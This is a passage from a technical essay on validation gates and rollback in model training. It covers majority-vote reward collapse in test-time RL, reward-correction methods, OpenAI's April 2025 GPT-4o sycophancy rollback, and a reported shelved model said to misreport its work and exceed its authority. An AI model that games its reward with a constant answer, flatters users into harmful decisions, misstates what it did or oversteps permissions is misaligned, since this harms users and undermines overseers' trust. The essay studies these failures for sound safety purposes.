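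A *no-change branch* tests this directly. Training splits at a checkpoint, and one copy continues with the old reward while another uses the new one. *LLM-ALSO* (Wu, Zheng and Xiong, 2026) applies this method to simulated agents that must cooperate to collect food on a grid. The task's own reward comes only when they collect food, which happens rarely at first. A language model therefore proposes extra rewards for steps such as exploring the grid or approaching food. All evaluations use the task's own reward, which is the true reward here.

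In most experiments, the main run lasts 2.05 million steps and pauses for a test at 1 million and at 1.5 million. Each test allows for one no-change branch and six with modified rewards, each 300,000 steps long. A branch's score combines its average, late and best performance, minus a penalty for instability. If a modified branch clearly beats the no-change branch, the main run continues from the end of that modified branch with its reward.

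In the run that Wu and colleagues describe in detail, the no-change branch scored 0.216 at the first test and the best modified branch scored 0.383, so the modified reward replaced the old one. At the second test, the no-change branch scored 0.765 and the six modified branches scored between 0.570 and 0.767. Five of the new rewards did worse than leaving the reward alone and the sixth did practically the same, so the gate rejected them all. All six would have looked like large improvements if compared with the first test's winning score of 0.383.

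This comparison is fairer than one with the past best score because it doesn't credit a new reward with learning that would have happened anyway, or measure it against a record set by luck. Comparing with the past best can make a reward look better or worse than it is. Suppose the next auxiliary reward in the invented LABPO run reaches 0.7690 after 400 updates. LABPO would keep it, because the record has risen by 0.0028. If training on the primary reward alone would have reached 0.7700, the auxiliary reward is slowing the policy's improvement. If it would have reached only 0.7640, the auxiliary reward is helping more than the 0.0028 gain suggests.

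However, the comparison is no more precise, because both branches are noisy. If their scores varied as much as LABPO's full runs did, a one-sided 5 percent test would need a threshold of about 0.006, or twelve times ε. Short branches from the same checkpoint probably vary less than full runs, but measuring how much less would require repeated branches.

#### What the branches cost

The two tests in LLM-ALSO can take 4.2 million steps, twice the length of the main run, although the winning branches become part of that run. Most of these steps go to trying six new rewards, and the no-change branches take only 600,000. Before the tests, LLM-ALSO uses another 5.1 million steps to search for an initial reward.

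For LABPO, the natural control would be a branch of 400 updates on the primary reward alone for each of the six auxiliary rewards. The branches would total 2,400 updates, as many as rollback discards in the worst case.

LLM-ALSO outperformed its competitors in most settings. On the hardest task, with one of the two learning algorithms, its return averaged 0.72 over training, compared with 0.42 for the original reward alone and 0.58 for a single reward that a language model chose in advance. None of the experiments removes the no-change branch, so its contribution is unknown. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that results from a short branch don't reliably predict a reward's effect over a long run.

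### Short branches can favour the wrong reward

*RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), from another team, shows how serious that limitation can be. Its method, RHyVE, compares rewards by copying a policy along with its value function and optimizer state, training each copy on a different reward, and scoring all the copies on the same task. If the current reward is one of the candidates, the copy trained on it serves as the no-change branch. The main experiments use three rewards for a simulated robot arm opening a cabinet.

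They repeated each comparison several times and called it reliable if the same reward won at least 75 percent of the time and the lower confidence bound on its lead was above 0.01. At checkpoint 500, no branch length gave a reliable winner. At checkpoint 1,000, branches of 200 and 400 updates gave one, but branches of 50 and 100 did not. At checkpoint 1,500, branches of 50 and 100 updates reliably favoured one reward, while branches of 400 updates reliably favoured another. A short test can therefore favour one reward consistently across repeats even when a longer test would favour a different one.

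The early failures matter for LABPO because it gives each auxiliary reward a single turn, and a weak policy may gain nothing from a reward that would help it later. The experiment with five reward orders suggests this was not a serious problem for LABPO's six rewards, but Hu and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for other rewards.

RHyVE uses such comparisons to decide whether to train on one reward throughout or to switch once. For the robot arm, Wu and colleagues chose a short warm-up on an easier reward that gives frequent feedback, then switched to one closer to the actual task. Over eight seeds, this schedule reached an average peak success of 0.389 and ended at 0.163. Training on the second reward from the start reached 0.215 and ended at 0.022.

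The comparisons between rewards also use computation, so the team gave the simpler method an equivalent amount of extra training. Its peak rose to 0.339, closing about 70 percent of the original 0.174 gap between the peaks, but it still ended at 0.019. The peaks varied so much between seeds that the original gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.305). The schedule's advantage in keeping what the policy learned looks more convincing than its advantage in peak performance.

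Methods that chose the reward automatically during training did worse than the fixed schedule. Their peaks were between 0.051 and 0.113, below even the peak of the run that never changed its reward. Some switched too late or not at all, and others picked a reward whose early lead did not last. LABPO also changes rewards in response to recent scores, but it restores the best checkpoint when a reward stops helping, which these methods did not do.

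Testing more rewards makes the comparison slower and less reliable. It took 1,732 seconds with three candidates and identified the best reward every time, but with ten it took 5,850 seconds and was right half the time.

### Rolling back the data in Pioneer Agent

Pioneer Agent applies a gate and rollback to supervised fine-tuning, where the likely source of error is the training data and not a reward. In *Pioneer Agent*, Atreja, White and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent that repairs small models already in use. The agent collects a model's mistakes, builds a training set to correct them, and trains a new version. It normally accepts the new version only if

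- it scores at least 96 percent on the logged mistakes, and
- it gets no more than two answers wrong in a sample that the old version got right.

The new version must also pass the second check on the evaluation set from the previous round. If its score is lower than the previous version's, the agent returns to the earlier data and settings.

Each attempt starts from the same base model, so rollback only requires going back to an earlier data set. No optimizer state or partly learned behaviour carries over from the failed attempt. Restarting each time is practical because the models are small and train in 2 to 30 minutes.

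In one case, a model that sorts customer requests into 30 categories had made 453 mistakes in 2,999 requests. The first new version corrected 450 of them and got one request wrong in a sample of 198 that the original model had sorted correctly. The agent then added 17 examples aimed at the remaining mistakes, but the share corrected fell from 99.3 to 98.5 percent, so the agent rolled back.

That drop is about four answers, which could be chance. Rolling back was still sensible, because the second version could have gained at most three answers and showed no sign of doing so. The 99.3 percent is a generous estimate, because the agent tested the model on logged mistakes whose corrected versions were in the training data. Part of the score may therefore reflect memorization.

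Atreja and colleagues also simulated longer deployments in which misleading examples accumulated in the logs. On school mathematics problems, the agent's model improved from 75.9 to 81.2 percent, while a model trained on everything fell from 71.6 to 64.7 percent. The agent's score could not have fallen, because the agent kept the previous version whenever a new one did worse. The agent also filtered out misleading examples, and these results don't separate the effect of filtering from that of rollback.

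A second experiment suggests that filtering mattered more than rollback. When all the examples had correct labels, the agent's model scored 72.2 percent, a model trained once on clean data without any rollback scored 71.2, and one trained on everything scored about 64.

Performance can still fall over successive updates, although Atreja and colleagues describe the checks as a ratchet that prevents this. Each update may break two answers, and the agent looks back only one round. Without a fixed reference of the kind Lonkar requires, these small losses can add up.

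## Majority-vote rewards: training with no trusted score to validate against

LABPO and Pioneer Agent could check a model against known answers. When the answers to the training questions are unknown, developers can instead reward a model for giving the answer it produces most often. This often raises accuracy at first, because the most common of many answers is right more often than a single answer. The same reward can later lower accuracy, and a validation score based on the model's own votes will keep rising as accuracy falls.

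### How votes become rewards

*Test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL) trains a model on the very questions it has to answer:

1. The policy writes many responses to a question, typically 32 or 64.
2. The commonest final answer becomes the label.
3. Each response earns 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.
4. GRPO or a similar algorithm updates the policy, and the updated policy casts the next vote.

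Developers can also use this reward on an ordinary training set and test the model on other questions.

Suppose a policy gives one wrong answer to a question 40 percent of the time and the right answer 35 percent. The other 25 percent is spread thinly over many other wrong answers. The table assumes that the leading answer wins every vote, and that each round reaches the exact optimum for β = 1 and then resets the reference.

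| Round | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 64.4% | 20.7% | 14.8% |
| 2 | 83.1% | 9.8% | 7.0% |
| 3 | 93.1% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| 4 | 97.3% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The wrong answer's lead grows from 5 points to 44 after one round and 73 after two. Once all the responses in a group agree, GRPO gets no further signal from the question, so the wrong answer stays.

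On this question, the vote accepts none of the correct responses and 62 percent of the wrong ones, so J = −0.62. If the right answer had been the most common, the vote would have accepted every correct response and no wrong ones, and J would have been 1. A majority vote is therefore as good as an answer key on some questions and worse than chance on others, and the votes alone don't show which.

In practice, the leading answer doesn't win every vote. With 32 responses, the wrong answer wins about 59 percent of the time, the right one wins about 33 percent, and the rest are ties. If the right answer wins the first vote, one exact round raises its probability from 35 to 59 percent. If it loses, its chance of winning the next vote falls well below 1 percent. Real updates are much smaller, so many votes can pass before one answer takes over.

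Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two sources of error. In *population-majority bias*, the policy's commonest answer is wrong. In *finite-rollout variation*, the sample happens to produce a different winner from the policy's commonest answer. If only two answers are possible and a response is right with probability ρ, the chance of such an upset with m responses is at most

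exp( −2m (ρ − ½)² ).

Sampling more responses removes the variation but not the bias. In the example, it makes the outcome worse, because with 1,024 responses the wrong answer would win the vote about 97 percent of the time. Without outside supervision, a developer generally can't identify the bias, since a large majority for a wrong answer looks the same as one for a right answer.

### The evidence of collapse

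Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, on majority votes over 32 responses. They compared this with training on the true answers, using three training sets. On two of the sets, voting did about as well on held-out competition problems. On the third, DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy with voting at first rose as fast as with true answers, peaked after about 400 to 600 updates, and then collapsed, while the run with true answers kept improving. Voting also led to a collapse on one of the easier sets when the team trained for more than two passes through the data.

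As accuracy collapsed, the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. This policy is optimal under the reward, as Shafayat and colleagues point out, because a model that answers "7" to every question always matches its own majority vote.

This failure is a systematic reward error that the policy itself creates. It is worse than the one in the table, where a wrong answer wins the vote on a single question, because the policy can learn one constant answer and earn reward with it on every question. The magic words in the arithmetic experiments worked in much the same way.

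When the same team trained on only the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, accuracy did not collapse. The model settled on one answer per problem and stopped receiving a training signal. The team suggests that small question sets are safer because the model's answers to each problem all agree before it learns to give the same answer to every problem.

The reliability study shows that a small set is not enough protection. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a much weaker model, on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Almost all the labels were wrong from the start. Agreement rose to nearly one, while accuracy fell from the untrained model's 0.8 percent to zero. The loss was larger on 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of advanced knowledge, where TTRL reduced the same model's accuracy from 39.5 to 10.9 percent.

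Such failures were a minority of the 30 TTRL runs, which covered five models and six sets of questions. Twenty-three runs ended above the starting model, four ended below it and three collapsed. The study scores the last checkpoint of each run because a user without labels wouldn't know when to stop. The study's method addresses the sampling variation by making smaller updates on questions with a weak majority. It ended at 45.3 percent on the MMLU-Pro questions but still collapsed on AIME 2025 with both models that had collapsed there under TTRL.

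#### Losses that the average hides

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Lin, Kuai and colleagues followed individual questions through training. The model could already reliably solve 44.5 percent of them. Only 0.7 percent went from unsolved to solved, while the model got worse at 21.6 percent. Most of the measured gain came from the model giving its existing right answers more consistently.

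The losses depended heavily on the model. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 53.8 percent of questions got worse for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.8 percent for Qwen3-4B, which already solved most of them. Llama's average accuracy still rose from 43.9 to 52.1 percent. Unless the two figures come from different checkpoints, many of Llama's losses must have been partial, because a model that always failed 53.8 percent of the questions could score at most 46.2 percent.

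Lin and colleagues also looked at the questions that Llama ended up answering badly. On these questions, the right answer won about 58 percent of the votes early in training and almost none by the final third. They call the period before this loss the *correct-answer extinction window*. Some of the decline comes from choosing the questions by how they ended, but the early figure shows that the right answer often had a majority before training removed it.

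They also propose a warning signal that needs no labels, the *flip rate*, which is the share of questions whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. It rises while answers compete and falls as each question settles on one, before the damage shows in average accuracy. Because it also falls when questions settle on right answers, it can show that the window is closing but not whether the answers are right.

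### Why a gate fails on the same votes

A developer could add a gate that promotes a candidate if agreement on held-out questions rises by at least 0.02. If those questions resemble the one in the table, agreement rises by 0.24, 0.19, 0.10 and 0.04 in the first four rounds, so the gate promotes all four candidates. It first rejects one in round five, when the right answer's share has already fallen from 35 percent to 1.6 percent. As with any biased score, adding held-out questions doesn't help, and the constant-answer policy would get perfect agreement.

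A developer could instead freeze the starting model's majority answers and use them as the validation key. This gate would catch a policy that gives the same answer to every question, since that answer matches few of the frozen labels. It would miss the failure in the table, because the frozen label there is the same wrong answer. It would also penalize a policy for correcting the starting model's mistakes. If the frozen labels are right on 60 of 100 questions, a perfect policy scores 60, while a policy that reproduces every frozen label, including the 40 wrong ones, scores 100.

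Frozen labels are more useful as a training reward. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on labels from the untrained model's votes, training stayed stable and performance was comparable to live voting. Some labels were wrong, but the policy could no longer change them, so giving the same answer to every question no longer earned a high reward. Training only on the third of DAPO with the strongest initial majorities also prevented the collapse for three passes through the data, and selecting those questions required no ground-truth labels.

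Even a gate that uses true answers only partly solves the problem, because it measures average accuracy. Suppose there are 100 questions like the one in the example, and the right answer leads by 40 percent to 35 on 60 of them and trails by 35 to 40 on the rest. Average accuracy rises from 38 percent to 47, 54 and 57 over three rounds, so an exact gate accepts all three. Meanwhile, the right answer's share on the questions where it trailed falls from 35 percent to 4. The gate works as intended, but accuracy can't go much above 60 percent unless something changes the labels.

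### Substitutes that need no labels

#### AnchorLoop's frozen second opinion

In October 2026, Liao, Zhao and Cao (2026), in *Self-Evolve With a Reference*, introduced AnchorLoop, which adds a second voter. One copy of a model invents mathematics problems, and another, the executor, learns to solve them with the help of a Python interpreter. At the start of each iteration, AnchorLoop freezes a copy of the latest executor as the *anchor*. Both models answer each problem eight times, and each group of eight has its own majority answer. The executor's advantage is

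(1 − α) · A_current + α · A_history,

with α = 0.6. The first term rewards agreement with the current majority as usual. The second starts from agreement with the current majority minus agreement with the anchor's majority, and then normalizes the result within the group.

If the two majorities are the same, the subtracted term is zero, and the update shrinks to 40 percent of its usual strength. If they differ, the old majority answer gets the lowest score. Suppose four of the executor's eight responses give a new wrong answer, three give the right answer, which was the anchor's majority, and one gives something else. Ordinary voting assigns advantages of +1 to the new answer and −1 to everything else. AnchorLoop assigns +0.97 to the new answer, −1.13 to the right one and −0.48 to the remaining one. So when the majority changes, the anchor pushes the policy away from its earlier answer rather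 than holding it there. This speeds up a correction if the new majority is right, but it also speeds up the loss of a right answer if a wrong one replaces it.

The method improved performance over three iterations. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 55.2 percent on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 52.7 for Agent0, a similar two-agent system without an anchor. An anchor fixed to the base model reached 53.0. After a fourth iteration, the refreshed anchor scored 56.3 and the fixed one 53.3. Liao and colleagues refresh the anchor every time without testing whether the new executor is better, and they state that their signal measures agreement rather than correctness.

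These results favour moving the reference forward while voting still works. Neither version collapsed, so the results don't show what a refreshed anchor would do in a collapse. If an executor had already learned to give a constant answer, AnchorLoop would copy that executor into the next anchor. Once all eight of the executor's answers agree, both terms of the advantage are zero, whatever the anchor answers.

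#### Watching each question

TTRL-Guard, the method that Lin and colleagues built on the flip rate, tracks each question's recent majority answers and makes three changes:

- While a label keeps changing, it reduces the reward for matching it.
- During the same period, it gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes.
- If a question was once contested and now has a strong majority, it skips some of the updates on that question.

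In the example, the right answer would qualify for the small reward at 35 percent of the votes, but usually not after one lost round reduces it to 21 percent, so the protection has to begin early. The rule for skipping updates applies equally whether the model has settled on a right or wrong answer to a question, so it slows learning in both cases. TTRL-Guard also never restores earlier weights, so it leaves existing damage in place. A rollback could bring back the lost answers, but it would also undo the gains on every other question.

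TTRL-Guard raised the average score on four mathematics benchmarks from ordinary TTRL's 24.1 percent to 29.2 percent for Llama-3.2-3B, from 42.3 to 45.5 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 57.6 to 59.7 for Qwen3-4B. The largest gain for Qwen2.5-7B, from 15.6 to 24.1 percent on AIME 2025, amounts to between two and three problems out of 30. The drop in the share of questions on which Llama got worse is more convincing, although that share was still 28.0 percent, down from 60.2 percent.

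#### Choosing a checkpoint from the training log

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, pick a checkpoint without a validation set. They take the training questions from the last 100 updates, keep roughly the 3 to 10 percent on which the model was least confident, and average the reward on those. They then choose the checkpoint with the highest average, on the premise that rewards on hard questions separate good checkpoints from bad ones better than rewards on easy questions do.

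Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on models of up to a billion parameters. For each of three training sets, they compared results in 12 cases, covering three models and four benchmarks. The method gave the best result, or tied for it, in 6, 9 and 5 of the 12 cases, respectively. That beat choosing by validation reward, but the comparison still used some validation data, because they tuned the percentage of questions on MATH-500, one of the four benchmarks.

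More important here, the rewards in their log came from known answers. With majority-vote rewards, the same rule would rank checkpoints by how strongly the model's answers agree with each other on the questions where the majority answer is least reliable. On the DAPO run, it would probably have chosen a collapsed checkpoint, since the reward was highest after the collapse.

A developer could still use the training log to decide when to roll back. In that run, reward and KL divergence jumped together, so the developer could stop training when both rise sharply and return to a checkpoint from before the jump. Counting how often different questions receive the same final answer would be a more direct test for a constant answer. Neither check would detect a model slowly losing the right answer on individual questions.

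### Buying true answers for the most harmful errors

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, first confirmed that wrong labels cause the collapse. They trained Qwen3 models on DAPO with majority votes as labels, but gave zero weight to every question whose majority answer was wrong, and training stayed stable. A developer without the correct answers can't do this, so the researchers asked which answers are most worth obtaining.

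Their measure, the *corrective advantage gap*, compares the advantages that GRPO would compute from the true answer with those it computes from the vote:

gap = ‖ A_true − A_vote ‖.

If the vote is right, the gap between its advantages and the true ones is zero, and the label is wasted. Suppose instead that four of eight responses give the leading wrong answer, three give the right one and one gives another. The vote assigns +1 to the first four and −1 to the rest, while the true answer assigns +1.29 to the three right responses and −0.77 to the others. The gap is 5.3, close to the maximum of 5.7. If none of the eight responses is right, the true advantages are all zero and the gap is only 2.8. Labels are therefore most useful for questions that the model can sometimes answer but usually gets wrong in the same way.

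Computing the gap requires the true answer, so the paper's method, CARE, predicts it instead. One small classifier uses the model's internal activations, response lengths and the spread of the votes to estimate whether the majority is right. A second classifier predicts the gap for the doubtful questions. CARE keeps the vote on the most reliable questions, obtains true answers for 20 percent, and discards the rest. For the two larger models, it keeps the vote on 25 percent, so it discards more than half the data.

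The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Labels used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Votes, with 20% true answers chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| CARE, with 20% true answers | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True answers only | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Replacing a random fifth of the votes with true answers made almost no difference. With the same number of labels, CARE closed 55 to 88 percent of the gap to full supervision. With a label budget of 40 percent, it matched full supervision on the smallest model.

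Some of this advantage comes from discarding bad votes rather than from choosing good labels. Random selection and the other simple methods improved consistently when the team dropped all the votes and trained only on the bought labels. CARE still did better than most of these versions, but its lead over random selection in the table overstates the value of the classifiers.

### Scoring a tenth of the work for real

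CARE suits questions with short answers that someone can look up or work out. In other tasks, the true score is available but takes a lot of computation. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (August 2026) studied agents that build machine-learning models for data-science competitions. Running each solution requires its own machine, so they proposed using a *world model* to predict the score from the code. Their world model is a frozen copy of the agent's starting model, so its predictions are another form of self-assessment.

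They also run about 10 percent of the groups for real and use the results in two ways. First, they fit a rising curve from predicted to real scores, update it at every step, and apply it to all the other predictions. This reduces bias. Second, they give the groups with real scores a greater weight in the update,

1 + (current squared error) / (squared error after warm-up),

where the error is the difference between corrected predictions and real scores. If the predictions get worse, training relies more on the real scores.

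The bias is worth correcting in theory because more training doesn't remove it. Yang and colleagues bound the distance from the best achievable score by three terms. The first shrinks as training continues, and the second depends on noise and step size. The third is proportional to the square of the largest bias and stays constant throughout training. With correction, the third term also shrinks over time.

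A 9-billion-parameter agent gave these results on competitions it had not trained on. The score is the average percentile on the competition leaderboard.

| Source of reward | Score | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | 9.6 | – |
| Real execution for every group | 18.8 | 1,174 |
| World model only | 16.1 | 330 |
| World model and 10% real, no correction | 16.8 | – |
| World model and 10% real, both corrections | 21.6 | 349 |

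As with CARE, adding trusted data did little by itself, and most of the gain came from using those data to correct the remaining rewards. The theory doesn't predict that the corrected world model would beat real execution, so part of its 2.8-point lead may be chance.

The curve can change the size of a reward but not reverse the order of two predictions. In the three-response example, it can't score the exploit below the good response, because the proxy ranks the exploit higher. At best, it can give both the same score, about 0.95 at the starting probabilities. That would stop training from favouring the exploit. The good response would stay 20 times as common as the exploit, and true reward could approach 0.95, compared with 0.70 for the gated loop. However, the curve needs some examples of the exploit with their real scores, and at the start only one response in a hundred is an exploit.

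### Clean data for a gate or for the reward

Gating policy updates takes far fewer labels than correcting the rewards. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1 percent of the DAPO dataset, about 174 problems with true answers, and used them to decide when to stop training. The checkpoint they chose was close to the best one on every other test set, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same update on all of them. With one answer to each of 174 questions, a test at the 5 percent level is precise enough to catch a collapse, but it can't confirm a difference smaller than about 9 points between two policies that score near 50 percent.

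Confirming small improvements takes more labels. By the earlier calculation, each of twenty gates needs about 770 answers per policy to reliably detect a ten-point gain. Reusing the same 770 questions at every gate would require labels for 4 percent of DAPO, with some risk of overfitting to those questions. Using new questions at every gate would take 15,400 labels, nearly enough for the whole training set. CARE's 20 percent budget is about 3,480 labels for each of two passes through the data.

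Correcting the reward produces a gain that a gate can't provide. CARE defines its goal as the performance of the best checkpoint in a run. If its results table follows that definition, the "votes only" row shows what a perfect stopping rule would achieve, which is 36.5 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model. Correcting the reward raised the score to 43.6 percent.

In the example with 100 questions, votes alone can bring accuracy to about 60 percent, and a gate can only protect that result. Training on twenty true answers would raise the limit to 80 percent if they were all for the 40 questions with wrong majorities. If the developer chose the twenty at random, about eight would be for those questions, and the limit would be 68 percent. The real experiments with random labels did worse than this calculation suggests, probably because wrong votes on some questions also affect how the model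 answers others.

A developer with only a few hundred true answers should therefore use them for validation, where they can prevent a complete collapse, because they would correct only a small part of the reward. With several thousand, it makes sense to set aside a few hundred at random for the gate and use the rest to correct or discard bad labels. The two sets have to stay separate because the model soon fits the labeled questions it trains on. The questions CARE selects are also unusually hard, so accuracy on them would not represent accuracy on the whole task.

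Real execution allows some data to be used for both measurement and training. In Yang and colleagues' method, the real scores measure the current policy before they are used to update it. If the developer randomly picks which groups get real scores, the average of those scores is an unbiased estimate of true performance on the training tasks, and a gate could use it without any extra scoring. The gate would still need a smaller held-out set to check that the improvement carries over to new tasks.

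## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a release check that passed and a rollback that followed

A gate built on a model's own votes fails because it shares the reward's errors. Ratings from real users can have the same weakness. In April 2025, OpenAI added such ratings to the reward for GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's flagship model, and relied partly on users' approval in deciding to release the new version. That version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. OpenAI went back to the previous version within days.

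### From release to rollback

OpenAI published a short account of the episode in the week of the rollback (*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*) and a fuller one on May 2 (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The second gives these dates.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | Completed the release |
| April 26–27 | Watched early use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended |
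| Late on Sunday, April 27 | Changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly |
| Monday, April 28 | Began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) calls the users' backlash huge but reasonable and says the whole episode lasted about three and a half days.

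### A new reward and a weaker old one

OpenAI trains its updates on a reward that combines several signals. It tests many small changes separately and merges the promising ones into a single candidate. The April 2025 candidate included changes to how the model used feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses.

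Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Separate tests can miss such an effect. Suppose a candid answer and a flattering one are equally likely under the reference policy, and the reward is 0.3 higher for the candid one. By Lambert's formula with β = 0.1, the trained policy flatters 5 percent of the time. Now suppose three changes each shift the reward by 0.12 toward flattery. Any one of them raises the share of flattering answers to 14 percent, a rise of about 9 points. All three together raise it to 65 percent, a rise of 60 points, because the last change makes the reward higher for the flattering answer.

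A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but Lambert doubts that a thumbs-up is as informative. Lambert suspects that it partly rewards engaging answers over good ones, which could explain why thumbs ratings favour flattery. Lambert also quotes John Schulman, the lead developer of TRPO and PPO, as saying that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. For example, someone who asks whether a business plan is good often hopes to hear that it is.

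The evidence for this explanation is limited. OpenAI called it an early assessment and published no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed. Some well-respected people in the field suspected that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose. Lambert disagrees and attributes the episode to mistakes in training and evaluation.

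### Why the gate passed

In terms of the anchored loop, the version of GPT-4o already in service was the reference policy, the update was the candidate, and OpenAI's four kinds of release check were the gate.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
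| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small group of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Expert testers | Whether the model's behaviour felt right in extended use | Some felt that it was slightly off |

No release evaluation tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI knew about the issue. Its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the release process. It could have run a simple test by asking the model each question twice, with the user expressing opposite opinions, and counting how often the answer changed to match.

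The A/B test, which gives the old and new versions to different users and compares the results, could not make up for this gap because it measured users' approval, which the new reward signal had trained the model to win. If people rate flattering answers higher during training, they will probably do so in the test too.

A larger test would have made the wrong conclusion look more certain. Suppose flattery raises the share of positive ratings from 80 to 82 percent while the answers get worse (these figures are invented). With 100,000 ratings for each version, the difference is about 11 standard errors, so the candidate would pass any reasonable statistical threshold despite the bias in the ratings.

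The timing of the feedback made the bias worse, because a user who enjoys praise for a bad decision may click thumbs-up long before seeing the consequences. In its first account, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

#### The testers' doubts

The expert testers gave a vague warning. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, mainly because the users in the trial had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

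Lambert finds the decision understandable. AI researchers spend their careers improving measurable scores, and OpenAI had perhaps hundreds of them to look at before the release. Models also often feel odd, and it is hard to work out what is wrong with one, or whether anything is. But good scores, however many, are weak evidence about a fault that none of them measures. The impressions of the testers deserved more weight than their precision suggested, because the testers' judgement did not depend on whether an answer had pleased the person who asked.

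### What the rollback could not repair

OpenAI still had the old weights, so it could return to the previous version, which restored the old behaviour in about a day. The change to the system prompt was faster but only reduced the problem.

The old version was a safer but still imperfect reference. OpenAI described its behaviour as "more balanced", and internal discussions about sycophancy had begun before the April update. Rolling back fully also meant losing any improvements in the new weights, at least until OpenAI could train another update.

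The rollback did not correct the reward, so the next update could have been sycophantic too. OpenAI said it was changing its training methods to steer the model away from sycophancy and revising its use of feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That addresses the timing problem, but long-term satisfaction is still user approval, and it takes longer to measure. OpenAI did not publish the new feedback weights or measurements of sycophancy before and after the changes.

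The rollback also could not undo the model's effects on users. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, and OpenAI acknowledged that many had come to use it for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its safety work. Restoring the earlier weights would not have helped anyone who had already quit a job or ended a relationship on the model's encouragement. OpenAI gave no estimate of how often such things happened.

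### Letting a doubt block a release

OpenAI announced several changes to its release process:

- Treat behaviour problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good.
- Add tests for sycophancy, and improve the offline evaluations and A/B tests more generally.
- Give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing.
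- Let volunteers try some updates before release.
- Test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
- Announce even small updates, and list their known limitations.

The first change matters most because it lets OpenAI block a release on evidence from outside the metrics, even when the metrics are good. Under the earlier rules, the safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination more to track overall progress.

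A veto based on testers' impressions will also stop some good updates. Suppose one candidate in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80 percent of the faulty candidates and 20 percent of the sound ones. Out of 100 candidates, they will flag 8 faulty ones and 18 sound ones, so a strict veto blocks more than two good updates for every bad one. That may be acceptable if blocking means a week of investigation, since OpenAI can use the testers' concerns to decide where to look and can still release a sound update afterwards. If it had to abandon every flagged candidate, it would lose a fifth of the sound updates. OpenAI did not specify how strong or widely shared a concern must be to block a release.

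### GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later, on September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. The model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which assess whether a system follows human intent, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story published by CNA.

*OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Mint, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and it more often exceeded its authority, for instance by going ahead without asking the user's permission or by trying to use outside tools when that might be unsafe.

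Under Lonkar's two-part gate, GPT-6.1 Astra would have passed on its main objectives and failed on protected abilities. The two parts may also conflict. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", which means giving up at an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, and a reward for pushing through obstacles could easily teach a model to push past restrictions too.

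#### What is known of the standard

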